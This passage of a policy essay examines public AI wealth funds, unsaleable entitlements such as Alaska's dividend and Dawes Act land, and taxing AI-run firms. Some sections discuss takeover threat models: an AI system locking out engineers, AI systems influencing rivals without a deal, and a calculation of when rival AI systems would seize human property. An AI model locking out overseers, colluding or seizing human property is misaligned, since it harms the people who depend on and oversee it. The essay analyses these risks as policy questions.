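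Czech citizens couldn't sell their vouchers, but they could entrust them to private investment funds and sell the shares they later received. The funds gathered roughly 70% of the voucher points in the first round. One group of funds attracted customers by promising a tenfold return. Some fund and company managers then moved assets into their own businesses, a practice that became known as tunnelling. Small shareholders rarely had the information or the votes to stop them. A ban on selling shares would not have solved this problem, because it arose from who controlled the shares.

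Both countries had weak financial regulation and economies in upheaval, so an American scheme might go better. But people would still sell, even without fraud. If one person's part of the $7 trillion fund paid $1,030 in the first year and 2% more each year after that, it would be worth about $20,600 to an investor who required a 7% return and about $5,700 to someone with credit-card debt at 20%. Both would consider themselves better off trading at any price in between, and the investor would end up with the shares.

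If the buyer is a wealthy person, ownership becomes more concentrated but the human share of wealth doesn't change. If the buyer is an AI-run firm whose profits no human can draw on, the human share falls. A fund that doesn't let citizens sell prevents both outcomes, but it also stops the indebted citizen from using the $20,600 now, when it would be worth more to them.

### New firms and firms that only use AI

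A one-time stake in existing AI companies becomes a smaller share of all AI capital as new companies grow. If a fund owns half of companies that later hold only 20% of all AI capital, it owns 10% of the total. A donated 5% stake in the same companies would amount to 1%. The owners keep what they had but miss most of the growth, as the aristocracy did in Millidge's account.

The Sanders bill deals with this better than the label "one-time" tax suggests. A new company would owe half its stock once its AI revenue passed $200 million a year. Companies that had already paid would have to match any later share issue with an equal issue to the fund, so that the fund kept its half. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out that this includes shares given to employees.

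The matching rule would be expensive for growing companies. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company wants to raise $10 billion for a project worth $15 billion. If it sells new shares, the company becomes worth $115 billion. The new investors hold $10 billion and the fund holds half, or $57.5 billion. The original private shareholders are left with $47.5 billion, down from $50 billion, so they lose $2.5 billion on a profitable project. They would break even only if the project were worth twice its cost. If the company instead borrowed the $10 billion or used its profits, private shareholders would gain from any project worth more than it cost. The bill would therefore favour established, profitable companies over young ones that depend on selling shares.

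Companies could also try to move their headquarters abroad, but the bill would still tax a company that did so if it kept most of its shareholders or was still run mainly from the United States. This does little about a rival that starts abroad and stays there. The fund also would pay nothing to people outside the United States, who make up most of the humans whose share is at risk.

A larger gap is that the bill covers companies that supply AI and robots but not those that only use them. The town's hauliers, its bank and the AI-run food company would all be exempt. When rivalry among AI developers pushes the price of automated dispatching down from $14 an hour towards $1, most of what would have been the developers' profit goes to hauliers and their customers, so a fund that owns half of the developers' shares holds little of value. Policymakers who succeed in keeping AI developers competing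 may therefore make the fund's shares worth less.

OpenAI's broader fund would avoid this problem by also investing in firms that adopt AI. But if nearly every firm adopts AI, the fund would have to invest in the whole economy. A 5% stake in everything would be safer than a 50% stake in a few developers, but it would replace few people's wages.

### Could a common owner restrain competition?

Shares also carry votes, which might help workers more than dividends. In the layoff model, giving workers all the profits barely slowed automation. A single owner of all seven firms would automate 35% of tasks instead of 65%, because it would bear the whole loss when laid-off workers spent less.

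A fund with a stake in every firm might have part of the same effect. This is an inference from the model, which contains no such fund. Suppose the fund owns a fraction *θ* of each firm, every other shareholder owns shares in only one, and managers maximise the combined gains of all their shareholders. When a firm's layoffs reduce its rivals' sales, the fund loses on its stakes in those rivals. Managers then count a fraction *θ* of the harm to rivals, so

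automation = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *θℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)) ÷ *k*.

In the seven-firm example, a 50% stake in every firm lowers automation from 65% to 50%, halfway to the joint optimum, while a 5% stake lowers it only to 63.5%. A commission that also valued workers' wages, as the Sanders bill would require, might vote for even less automation.

The bill would rule this out, however, because it forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete, as an agreement to slow automation would. The fund would also own the wrong companies, since the firms that lay off dispatchers are hauliers rather than AI developers. The fund could still influence hauliers through the price of AI, but this would create a price-fixing cartel with a government agency at its centre. If every AI developer charged 0.30 more per task, hauliers would automate only as much as they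 would under the corrective tax, and the fund would receive half of the extra profit.

The ban on coordination protects customers, because an owner who can make rivals show restraint for workers' sake can also make them overcharge. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, warns that government board seats would threaten competition among AI firms. A narrower exception might let the commission coordinate on a published list of matters, such as keeping a human supervisor with the power to overrule an AI system. In the example of the two hauliers, a common owner with enough votes in both could keep the night supervisors without a fine, and each firm would earn 10 instead of 7.

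### A government that depends on the firms

Even votes that the commission may legally cast could serve the companies more than the public. Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in their *Guardian* essay, *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, that public ownership ties the government's interests to corporate profits. (The co-author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) If the public owns part of the chipmaker Nvidia, the fund's managers will be as eager as private investors for Nvidia to grow. The government would then have reasons to remove regulations, suppress competition and encourage inappropriate uses of AI.

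Collective ownership could give voters a financial reason to oppose safety rules. If a rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and the annual payment to each person would fall by about $100. Opponents could quote that figure to every voter, while supporters might have only a prevented disaster to point to, which is harder to show.

AI companies may support public stakes to win favourable treatment from government. Nathan Sanders and Schneier suspect that AI billionaires expect to gain more from favourable policies than they give up in shares. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation. Syzov cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's offer was partly meant to secure good relations with the administration.

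Norway is Nathan Sanders and Schneier's main evidence. They write that the Norwegian fund's stakes in oil companies don't seem to have made those companies greener, and that the government's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. The second claim is plausible, but the fund is probably not the main cause. Norway's government earns its oil money through high taxes on producers, direct shares in oil fields and a two-thirds stake in the oil company Equinor. It would depend on oil even if it spent all this money immediately. The fund invests the money in small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, which reduces the country's dependence over time. In 2019 the government decided to have the fund sell its shares in companies that only explore for and produce oil and gas, to limit Norway's exposure to the oil price.

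Norway's experience is therefore stronger evidence against a fund that holds half of a few AI companies and never sells than against one that accepts AI shares, sells them gradually and buys a little of everything. The second fund would lose less from an AI safety rule, but it would also have fewer votes in AI companies.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier would raise money and influence the industry by separate means. They would tax data centres' energy use or AI tokens for revenue, and use a public AI model that competes with private ones for influence. Their example is Apertus, which Swiss public institutions built with properly licensed data, though it doesn't seriously compete with the leading commercial models on performance. A tax reduces the problem of dependence, because taxing this year's use doesn't give the government a stake in every future profit. Some dependence remains, because a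 government that pays for hospitals with a token tax also wants people to use more tokens. A tax also leaves citizens with no assets if a later government repeals it.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes and say critics overlook their civic benefits. One such benefit could be transparency. Under the Sanders bill, the commission would disclose more than private shareholders usually do. It would publish all its votes at least once a quarter, so citizens could see whether it had put profit ahead of safety.

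### One owner and many AI systems

Common ownership need not defeat a disunity strategy. The strategy requires differences between AI systems, and these can remain when the firms using them have the same shareholders. If a fund owned half of each haulage firm, the firms could still use routing systems from different developers, with different training and no private channel between them. The bank's system could still report an attempt by the network's system to lock out the engineers.

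But a common owner would have a financial reason to remove those differences. Seven companies that each develop their own model repeat much of the same work, so an owner who wanted the highest joint profit would prefer them to share one. In the example of the twenty reviewers, the chance that nobody reports a flaw would rise from 12% to 90% if they all used the same model. An owner who values safety might pay for the duplication, but would have to defend the expense every year to citizens who want a larger payment.

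A common owner also gives an attacker a single target. Four of seven commissioners would direct half the votes in every large AI company in the country. Whoever bribed, threatened or deceived those four could weaken security at all the companies at once, whereas today an attacker would need to win over each company's owners separately. The commissioners would probably need AI help to follow the companies' decisions. If they all relied on the same AI system, that system could influence its developer and every rival company without making a deal with any other AI system.

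Fifty per cent is a useful limit because, with exactly half of the votes, the commission could block a decision but couldn't force one through if all the other shareholders opposed it. Senator Sanders emphasises the power to block in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. A power to block is less dangerous in the wrong hands than a power to command, though an attacker could still use it to stop a company from improving its security.

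Dividing ownership among several funds could reduce the danger further. Suppose ten funds each own 5% of every company, and each citizen belongs to one fund. Every fund loses when one company's layoffs reduce another's sales, so in the model the incentive to restrain automation is as strong as with one fund that owns half. But an attacker who captured one fund would control only 5% of the votes. If each fund instead owned half of a different group of companies, it would not have the same incentive to restrain automation, because it would again gain when its own companies took business from the others.

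The ten funds would have to hire different managers, use different AI advisers and keep the companies' technical secrets apart. They would also need protection from the government that created them, since a later Congress could merge them, take over their votes or spend their assets.

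## Entitlements that competition and governments cannot easily undo

Under public ownership, a later government can still cancel what an earlier one granted, and people who own shares outright can sell them to the AI-run food company. A binding entitlement is a legal claim to income, goods or a share of output that nobody can induce the holder to sell (the sale test) and that the state can't easily abolish or shrink (the cancellation test).

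Legal scholars usually describe such protections in terms from *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972). Suppose a resident owns a plot beside the cannery. Under a property rule, the food company can buy the plot only at a price the resident accepts. Under a liability rule, the company can take it without consent if it pays an amount that a court or council sets. If the plot is inalienable, the law forbids the sale even when both sides want it. All three rules can apply to one asset. A private buyer has to negotiate for a house, a government can take it for a public project if it pays compensation, and the owner can't validly sell it while drunk.

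Ordinary ownership is a property rule, and it fails the sale test. If the plot is worth $100,000 to the resident and $150,000 to the food company, they will agree on a price and both will be pleased. A liability rule is weaker still, because the resident can't refuse to sell. It may also become more tempting as AI-run firms look for land. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town that wants a park on land divided among 1,000 owners. Each owner values their parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in total, and the town's citizens would pay $10 million for the park. But each owner may hold out for a larger share of the $2 million difference, and the deal may collapse. A forced sale at an official price prevents such holdouts. A company that wanted to build a data centre across 1,000 gardens could make the same case, and the residents would end up with money instead of land.

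Only inalienability, which forbids the sale of an entitlement, passes the sale test. One reason to forbid a sale is that it harms other people who are too numerous to organise and pay the seller to refuse. In the town, each resident who sells voting shares to an AI-run firm leaves the other residents with slightly less control. Another is that people may want to stop themselves from giving in to a future temptation, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast. Calabresi and Melamed also warn that the stated reason for a ban may hide a wish to enrich one group at another's expense.

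The ban also has to cover borrowing against future payments, because a resident who pledged the next thirty years of payments to a lender would in effect have sold them. Trammell and Patel consider a related rule, a limit on how fast people may spend what they own. They think that without other redistribution, this limit might be necessary to stop the poorest from permanently using up assets that they and their heirs will depend on.

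### Money, goods or a share of output

A claim that nobody can buy or cancel may still become worthless, depending on what it promises. Suppose each of a town's 20,000 residents has a claim worth $20,000 a year, exactly enough to buy a year's necessities, such as rent, food and heating. The town produces $800 million a year, so the claims add up to half its output. The value of output then grows tenfold, to $8 billion, while the price of necessities triples because AI systems bid for land and energy.

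| Claim | Value per resident | Years of necessities it buys | Residents' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, at the start | $20,000 | 1 | 50% |
| Fixed in money | $20,000 | 0.33 | 5% |
| Fixed in goods | $60,000 | 1 | 15% |
| Fixed as a share of output | $200,000 | 3.33 | 50% |

People with the money claim can no longer afford to live in the town, which has become ten times richer, so they are disempowered in absolute terms. People with the goods claim live as they did before, but their share of output falls from 50% to 15%. Only the claim to a share of output protects both its holders' living standard and their relative position.

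Linking the money claim to consumer prices helps less than it seems. Suppose necessities make up half of the official price index and triple in price, while the other half, software and manufactured goods, falls in price by 90%. The index then rises by 55%, which raises the payment from $20,000 to $31,000, enough to buy necessities for about six months.

A share of output can also fail to cover what people need. If output halved and prices didn't change, a share that had just covered those needs would cover only half of them. The share would also fall short if the price of necessities rose by more than output did. The safest promise is therefore the basket of goods or the share, whichever is larger. But somebody has to bear the risk in bad years, and a government that has promised the basket may have to pay for it when its revenue is lowest.

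Another advantage of goods is that some are hard to trade away. Calabresi and Melamed point out that giving people a good that is expensive to trade is nearly as effective as forbidding its sale. A resident can sign away a monthly payment in minutes, but a right to live in a particular flat is much harder to transfer. But the flat may be in the wrong place or too small for a growing family.

### Land that owners could sell

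The largest test of saleable land titles in American history began with the General Allotment Act of 1887, also called the Dawes Act. It let the president divide reservations, which tribes held in common, into individual plots, usually of 40 to 160 acres. The government would hold each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the Native American owner could not sell it. The owner would then receive full title.

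Native Americans lost between 60% and two thirds of their land in the 47 years from 1887 to 1934. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* gives the usual figures of 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934. Other counts are close. In NADP's *What Were the Results of Allotment?* (2023), the historian E.A. Schwartz uses government records to put the total at 136.4 million acres in 1887 and 72.7 million in 1920. The National Library of Medicine's *U.S. subdivides reservation land; sells off surplus* puts the whole loss at more than 86 million acres.

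Tribes ceded or sold most of that land to the government, rather than losing it through individual sales. According to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation, about 60 million acres were "surplus" land, left over once each family had its plot, which the government acquired for settlers and companies. Another 27 million acres were lost after later laws made it easier for plots to leave Native ownership.

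Not all of these losses were willing sales. Many plots were unsuitable for farming, the Act provided no equipment, and some owners sold because they had nothing else to live on. From 1906 the secretary of the interior could declare an owner "competent" and end the trust without the owner's consent or knowledge. The plot then became taxable, and some owners lost their land at auction for unpaid taxes while they thought it was still in trust. The ban on sales protected the land only until officials removed it, so the claim failed the cancellation test first and then the sale test.

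Common ownership did not reliably protect land either. Schwartz's figures in the NADP article show that 47 reservations and similar units that the government had not allotted by 1904 had still lost over 37% of their land since 1887. He also describes the economist Leonard Carlson's comparison of two explanations for how the government chose which reservations to allot. Benefit to settlers, speculators and merchants explained the choices better than concern for the residents did. Calabresi and Melamed warn about this kind of hidden motive.

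In 1934 Congress ended the allotment of reservation land and kept the remaining trust plots in trust indefinitely. Plots that can't be sold have since lain beside plots that can, so economists can measure the effect of a ban on sales. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) compared neighbouring plots in satellite images. Saleable plots were 13% more likely to be developed and had 35% more land in cultivation. An owner who can't sell a plot can't offer it as security for a loan, and ownership also splits among heirs. If every owner left four heirs, one plot would have 256 owners after four generations.

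The same study also found that between 1974 and 2012, development on land that tribes still owned in common pulled ahead of development on individual trust plots as fast as development on saleable land did. A ban on sales may therefore do less damage when a group holds the asset. *Transforming Property*, a law review article, argues that proposals to make reservation land saleable echo the allotment policy and oversimplify what property rules can achieve by themselves.

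A yearly income avoids much of this problem. Nobody has to invest in it to make it productive, and heirs needn't divide it if it ends at death and each newborn receives a new one. The holder still can't borrow against it, so a resident with a good business idea and no other assets would have to find someone willing to lend without collateral.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaskans can't sell their place in the state's dividend scheme to outsiders, because the state pays only people who have lived there for the whole qualifying year. The scheme therefore nearly passes the sale test, but it has failed the cancellation test.

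In 1976 Alaska's voters amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from minerals into a Permanent Fund. The government may use the principal only for investments that produce income. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a dividend out of that income. An ordinary law sets the formula, which takes 21% of the fund's net income over the last five years and divides half of the result equally among eligible residents.

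In 2016 the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for the dividend, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed roughly half of it. Each eligible resident received $1,022. One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the money to go to residents automatically. The state's supreme court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Justice Winfree explained that the amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for income coming out. The legislature has to approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it. The Alaska Department of Law noted that the ruling also meant the legislature's own cut in 2017 was constitutional.

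Overriding the governor's veto would have taken 45 of Alaska's 60 legislators, so the governor and sixteen legislators could halve a payment to the whole population. To spend the fund's principal, politicians would have to amend the constitution, which takes two thirds of each chamber and then a majority of voters. The dividend was easier to cut, even though the same voters and courts protected it, because it was guaranteed only by statute.

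The formula is still law, but the legislature continues to depart from it. For 2026 it set a dividend of $1,000 plus a $200 energy payment for nearly 600,000 people, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Keithley (2026), in *PFD cuts leave money on the table*, estimates that the formula would have produced a dividend of about $3,900. Keithley, who campaigns for the full dividend, points out that the legislature has an incentive to cut it because the money withheld from residents is the largest single source of revenue in the state's current budget.

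Governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins wants to amend the part of Alaska's constitution that governs the fund. *The fiscal amendment* (Keithley, 2026) warns that merging the fund's accounts without guaranteeing the dividend would protect the government's revenue but leave families exposed. A reasonable objection to a guarantee is that the state would have to pay the dividend even in a year when it needed the money for hospitals. The people who wrote the constitution regarded tying revenue to a fixed purpose as "a fiscal evil" because it takes spending decisions away from elected officials.

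### When a government no longer needs its citizens

Alaska's government cut the dividend while it still depended on Alaskans to work, vote and staff its offices. A constitution protects people only if someone enforces it. Calabresi and Melamed argue more generally that granting an entitlement doesn't by itself stop the stronger party from winning, because the state must also uphold it. In the town, the government would have to make AI-run firms pay the residents every year for life.

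Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them. Workers pay taxes, soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and officials use their own judgement when they apply the law. The need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily. AI could supply policing and administration as well as revenue.

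Suppose the residents' entitlement costs the government $400 million a year. If the government cancels it, the residents will stop working and paying taxes, which would cost the government $600 million a year. Cancelling would lose the government $200 million a year, so it keeps paying. Automation then reduces the annual cost of a strike to $10 million. Cancelling would now save $390 million a year, although the law and the residents' wishes haven't changed.

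In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies that earn their money from AI would have less reason to invest in people. They compare this to the "resource curse" of countries where oil or minerals make rulers rich while most people stay poor. Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) describes a worst case of what might follow, which it does not present as a forecast. European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up some wealth and power to prevent riots and strikes. If machines did the work and surveillance prevented the riots, elites would have no material reason to pay for a basic income, and might also dismantle public schools, healthcare and pensions. Carvalho cites research which found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that the technology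 quelled the unrest.

States must have other reasons to look after people besides depending on their work. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who have stopped working but still vote, and whose children expect to grow old too. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it has kept them. Oil wealth seems to reduce governments' need to listen to their citizens, but whether they still listen depends a lot on the institutions that exist when the money arrives.

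Trammell and Patel are more optimistic about keeping democratic control. They suggest that power can come from being able to cause destruction as well as from being necessary for production, and that societies might find ways to spread enough of it for everyone to have a say. A commenter who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that biological weapons threaten humans much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that if the threat did work, it would give states a reason to keep fewer people, under closer control. These replies are convincing, and nobody should want to rely on a claim to income that depends on being able to start an epidemic.

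Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose members of its councils. He accepts that they would have less expertise, but thinks this would matter less if AI could supply it. Lobbyists couldn't pick these legislators in advance or offer to pay for their next campaign. Selection by lot would make it harder for a small elite to control the vote on an entitlement, but it wouldn't make police robots obey the result.

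### Whether rival AI systems would defend human property

AI systems' need for protection from each other might also protect humans. In the 2009 essay "Prefer Law to Values", the economist Robin Hanson argues that people should care more about whether everyone lives under a law that keeps the peace than about whether future machines share their values. Machines that trade with each other would need secure property and enforceable contracts. If they confiscated human property, they would weaken the rules that protect their own. Hanson compares humans in this position to retired people today, whose savings younger workers could take by force but don't.

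*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, proposes giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Systems with these rights could gain more from continuing to trade with humans than from attacking them, and would have something to lose if they attacked.

The best argument that disunity protects humans from more than a takeover is that many rival AI systems that don't trust each other would badly need a court to settle their disputes, and humans could use the same court. A single dominant system wouldn't need one because it would have no equals to settle disputes with.

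A simple calculation shows how much the argument can bear. Suppose humans own a fraction *h* of all property, and AI systems consider seizing it and dividing it in proportion to what each already owns. Each system's wealth would be multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). But the seizure also sets a precedent, which adds a probability *q* that others will later seize everything that system owns. Its expected wealth changes by a factor of

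(1 − *q*)/(1 − *h*),

so the seizure pays only if *h* is greater than *q*. If humans own half of everything, a 2% risk to each AI system is far too small to deter it. If they own 1%, the same risk is enough. Humans with little property are in this respect safer than humans with a lot, even before counting what AI systems would lose in trade.

The protection disappears if the law can single humans out. If a rule barred only humans from owning land suitable for computing, every AI system would know that its own land was safe. *q* would be close to zero, and seizing even 1% would be worthwhile. Allotment shows that such a rule can last. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation describes how settlers held full title to their land while Native American owners came under separate rules about trust, competence and inheritance. Those rules helped to move tens of millions of acres out of Native ownership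 without making settlers' titles any less secure. The law could distinguish humans from machines at least as easily as it distinguished Native Americans from settlers.

AI systems might also stop needing the courts that humans use. If they could inspect each other's source code and make binding commitments, as the Foresight Institute suggests, they could settle their disputes privately. Humans' property titles would then depend on a legal system that the most powerful owners no longer had reason to maintain.

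Even when the argument works, it protects the cannery's owner rather than the town. A court that upholds a resident's title to the cannery will uphold the food company's title just as faithfully after the sale. Carvalho quotes Adam Smith's view that government arose alongside unequal fortunes and helped to preserve them. AI-run firms that wanted secure property might well see a tax to support residents as a threat to it.

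The two tests also conflict, because an unsaleable claim that only humans can hold is a separate legal category that lawmakers can abolish without alarming anyone else. A partial solution is to separate the asset from the claim on it. A fund could own the same class of shares as AI-run firms do, while residents held unsaleable claims on the fund. Cancelling the shares would then worry every other shareholder. A government could still take the payments without touching the shares, as Alaska's did, so the residents' claims on the fund would need their own constitutional protection.

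### Paying for the claim

A basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It could deliver any of the three kinds of claim without changing how many tasks firms automate. In the town's later economy of $8 billion, a year's necessities for every resident would cost $1.2 billion, or 15% of output. Preserving the residents' original half share of output would cost $4 billion. This money could not come from wages, since the payment is meant to replace them.

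Trammell and Patel expect one part of taxation to get easier while democracy lasts. Governments today limit taxes partly so that people still have a reason to work hard and start companies. When machines do both, this reason for limiting taxes becomes much weaker. Governments would still have to find something to tax that doesn't shrink or move elsewhere in response.

Land and other natural resources are the obvious things to tax, because their owners can't move them abroad. But they earn only about 5% of global income. Even if the town took all of that, it would collect $400 million, or $20,000 a resident, which is a third of what necessities would then cost. A resource tax does have the rare advantage that its revenue grows with the prices that hurt residents. If AI systems bid up land and energy until natural resources earned 15% of income, the same tax would raise $60,000 a resident,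 enough to cover all the necessities.

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect governments to need different taxes at different stages. When AI first displaces workers, taxes on consumption could replace taxes on wages. Later, AI systems may absorb more and more of the economy's resources, and human consumption would then be too small a tax base. In the town, for example, if residents spend $1.2 billion and AI-run firms reinvest the other $6.8 billion, a tax on residents' spending mostly takes money from the people it is meant to support.

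Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing autonomous AI systems at this later stage to harvesting a growing stock, such as fish, where taking more now leaves less to grow. Suppose AI-run firms own $10 billion and their wealth grows by 20% a year before tax. A yearly tax of 10% of that wealth raises $1 billion at first, while a 2% tax raises $200 million. With continuous growth, the two taxes raise the same amount each year after about 20 years, and the lower tax raises more from then on. A patient government would therefore tax lightly. But after those 20 years the firms would have about 37 times their starting wealth, compared with 7 times under the higher tax, and the government would be relying on its power to collect from them. A government that doubted it would keep that power should tax more heavily from the start.

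Trammell and Patel's main proposal is a steeply progressive tax on capital. Unlike a basic income alone, it would spread ownership as well as income. They acknowledge that it would be expensive. It discourages saving, and in an economy that grows by accumulating machines, less saving means permanently slower growth. It also drives capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and, when one raises its tax, sends all new investment to the other. At a return of 5% a year, the second country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years, and at a return of 100%, after about seven months.

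Trammell and Patel conclude that governments would have to agree on a global tax, and that making it last might become the world's most pressing problem. Countries can pressure tax havens today because havens have small economies. If capital could grow without workers, a haven that attracted enough of it might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Governments would then face the hauliers' problem, with no authority above them to impose a fine.

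Some wealth might escape taxation without leaving the country. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, pays staff and buys food, and the government taxes each step. The family then converts the factory to make robots, which grow its food, build its houses and run its household. It no longer sells, hires or buys, so there are no sales, wages or profits to tax. A claim to a share of output would also exclude this production if statisticians counted only what people sell. A land tax would still apply to the family's fields, and a capital tax could apply to the robots if officials managed to find and value them.

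Carvalho also expects governments that lose their income tax to negotiate with AI companies over how to replace it, which would give the companies influence over what the government pays for. A constitution could reduce that influence by assigning a fixed part of land or capital taxes directly to residents, as Alaska's constitution assigns royalties to its fund. The companies would still have a reason to campaign to repeal that provision, and they would have more money for the campaign each year.
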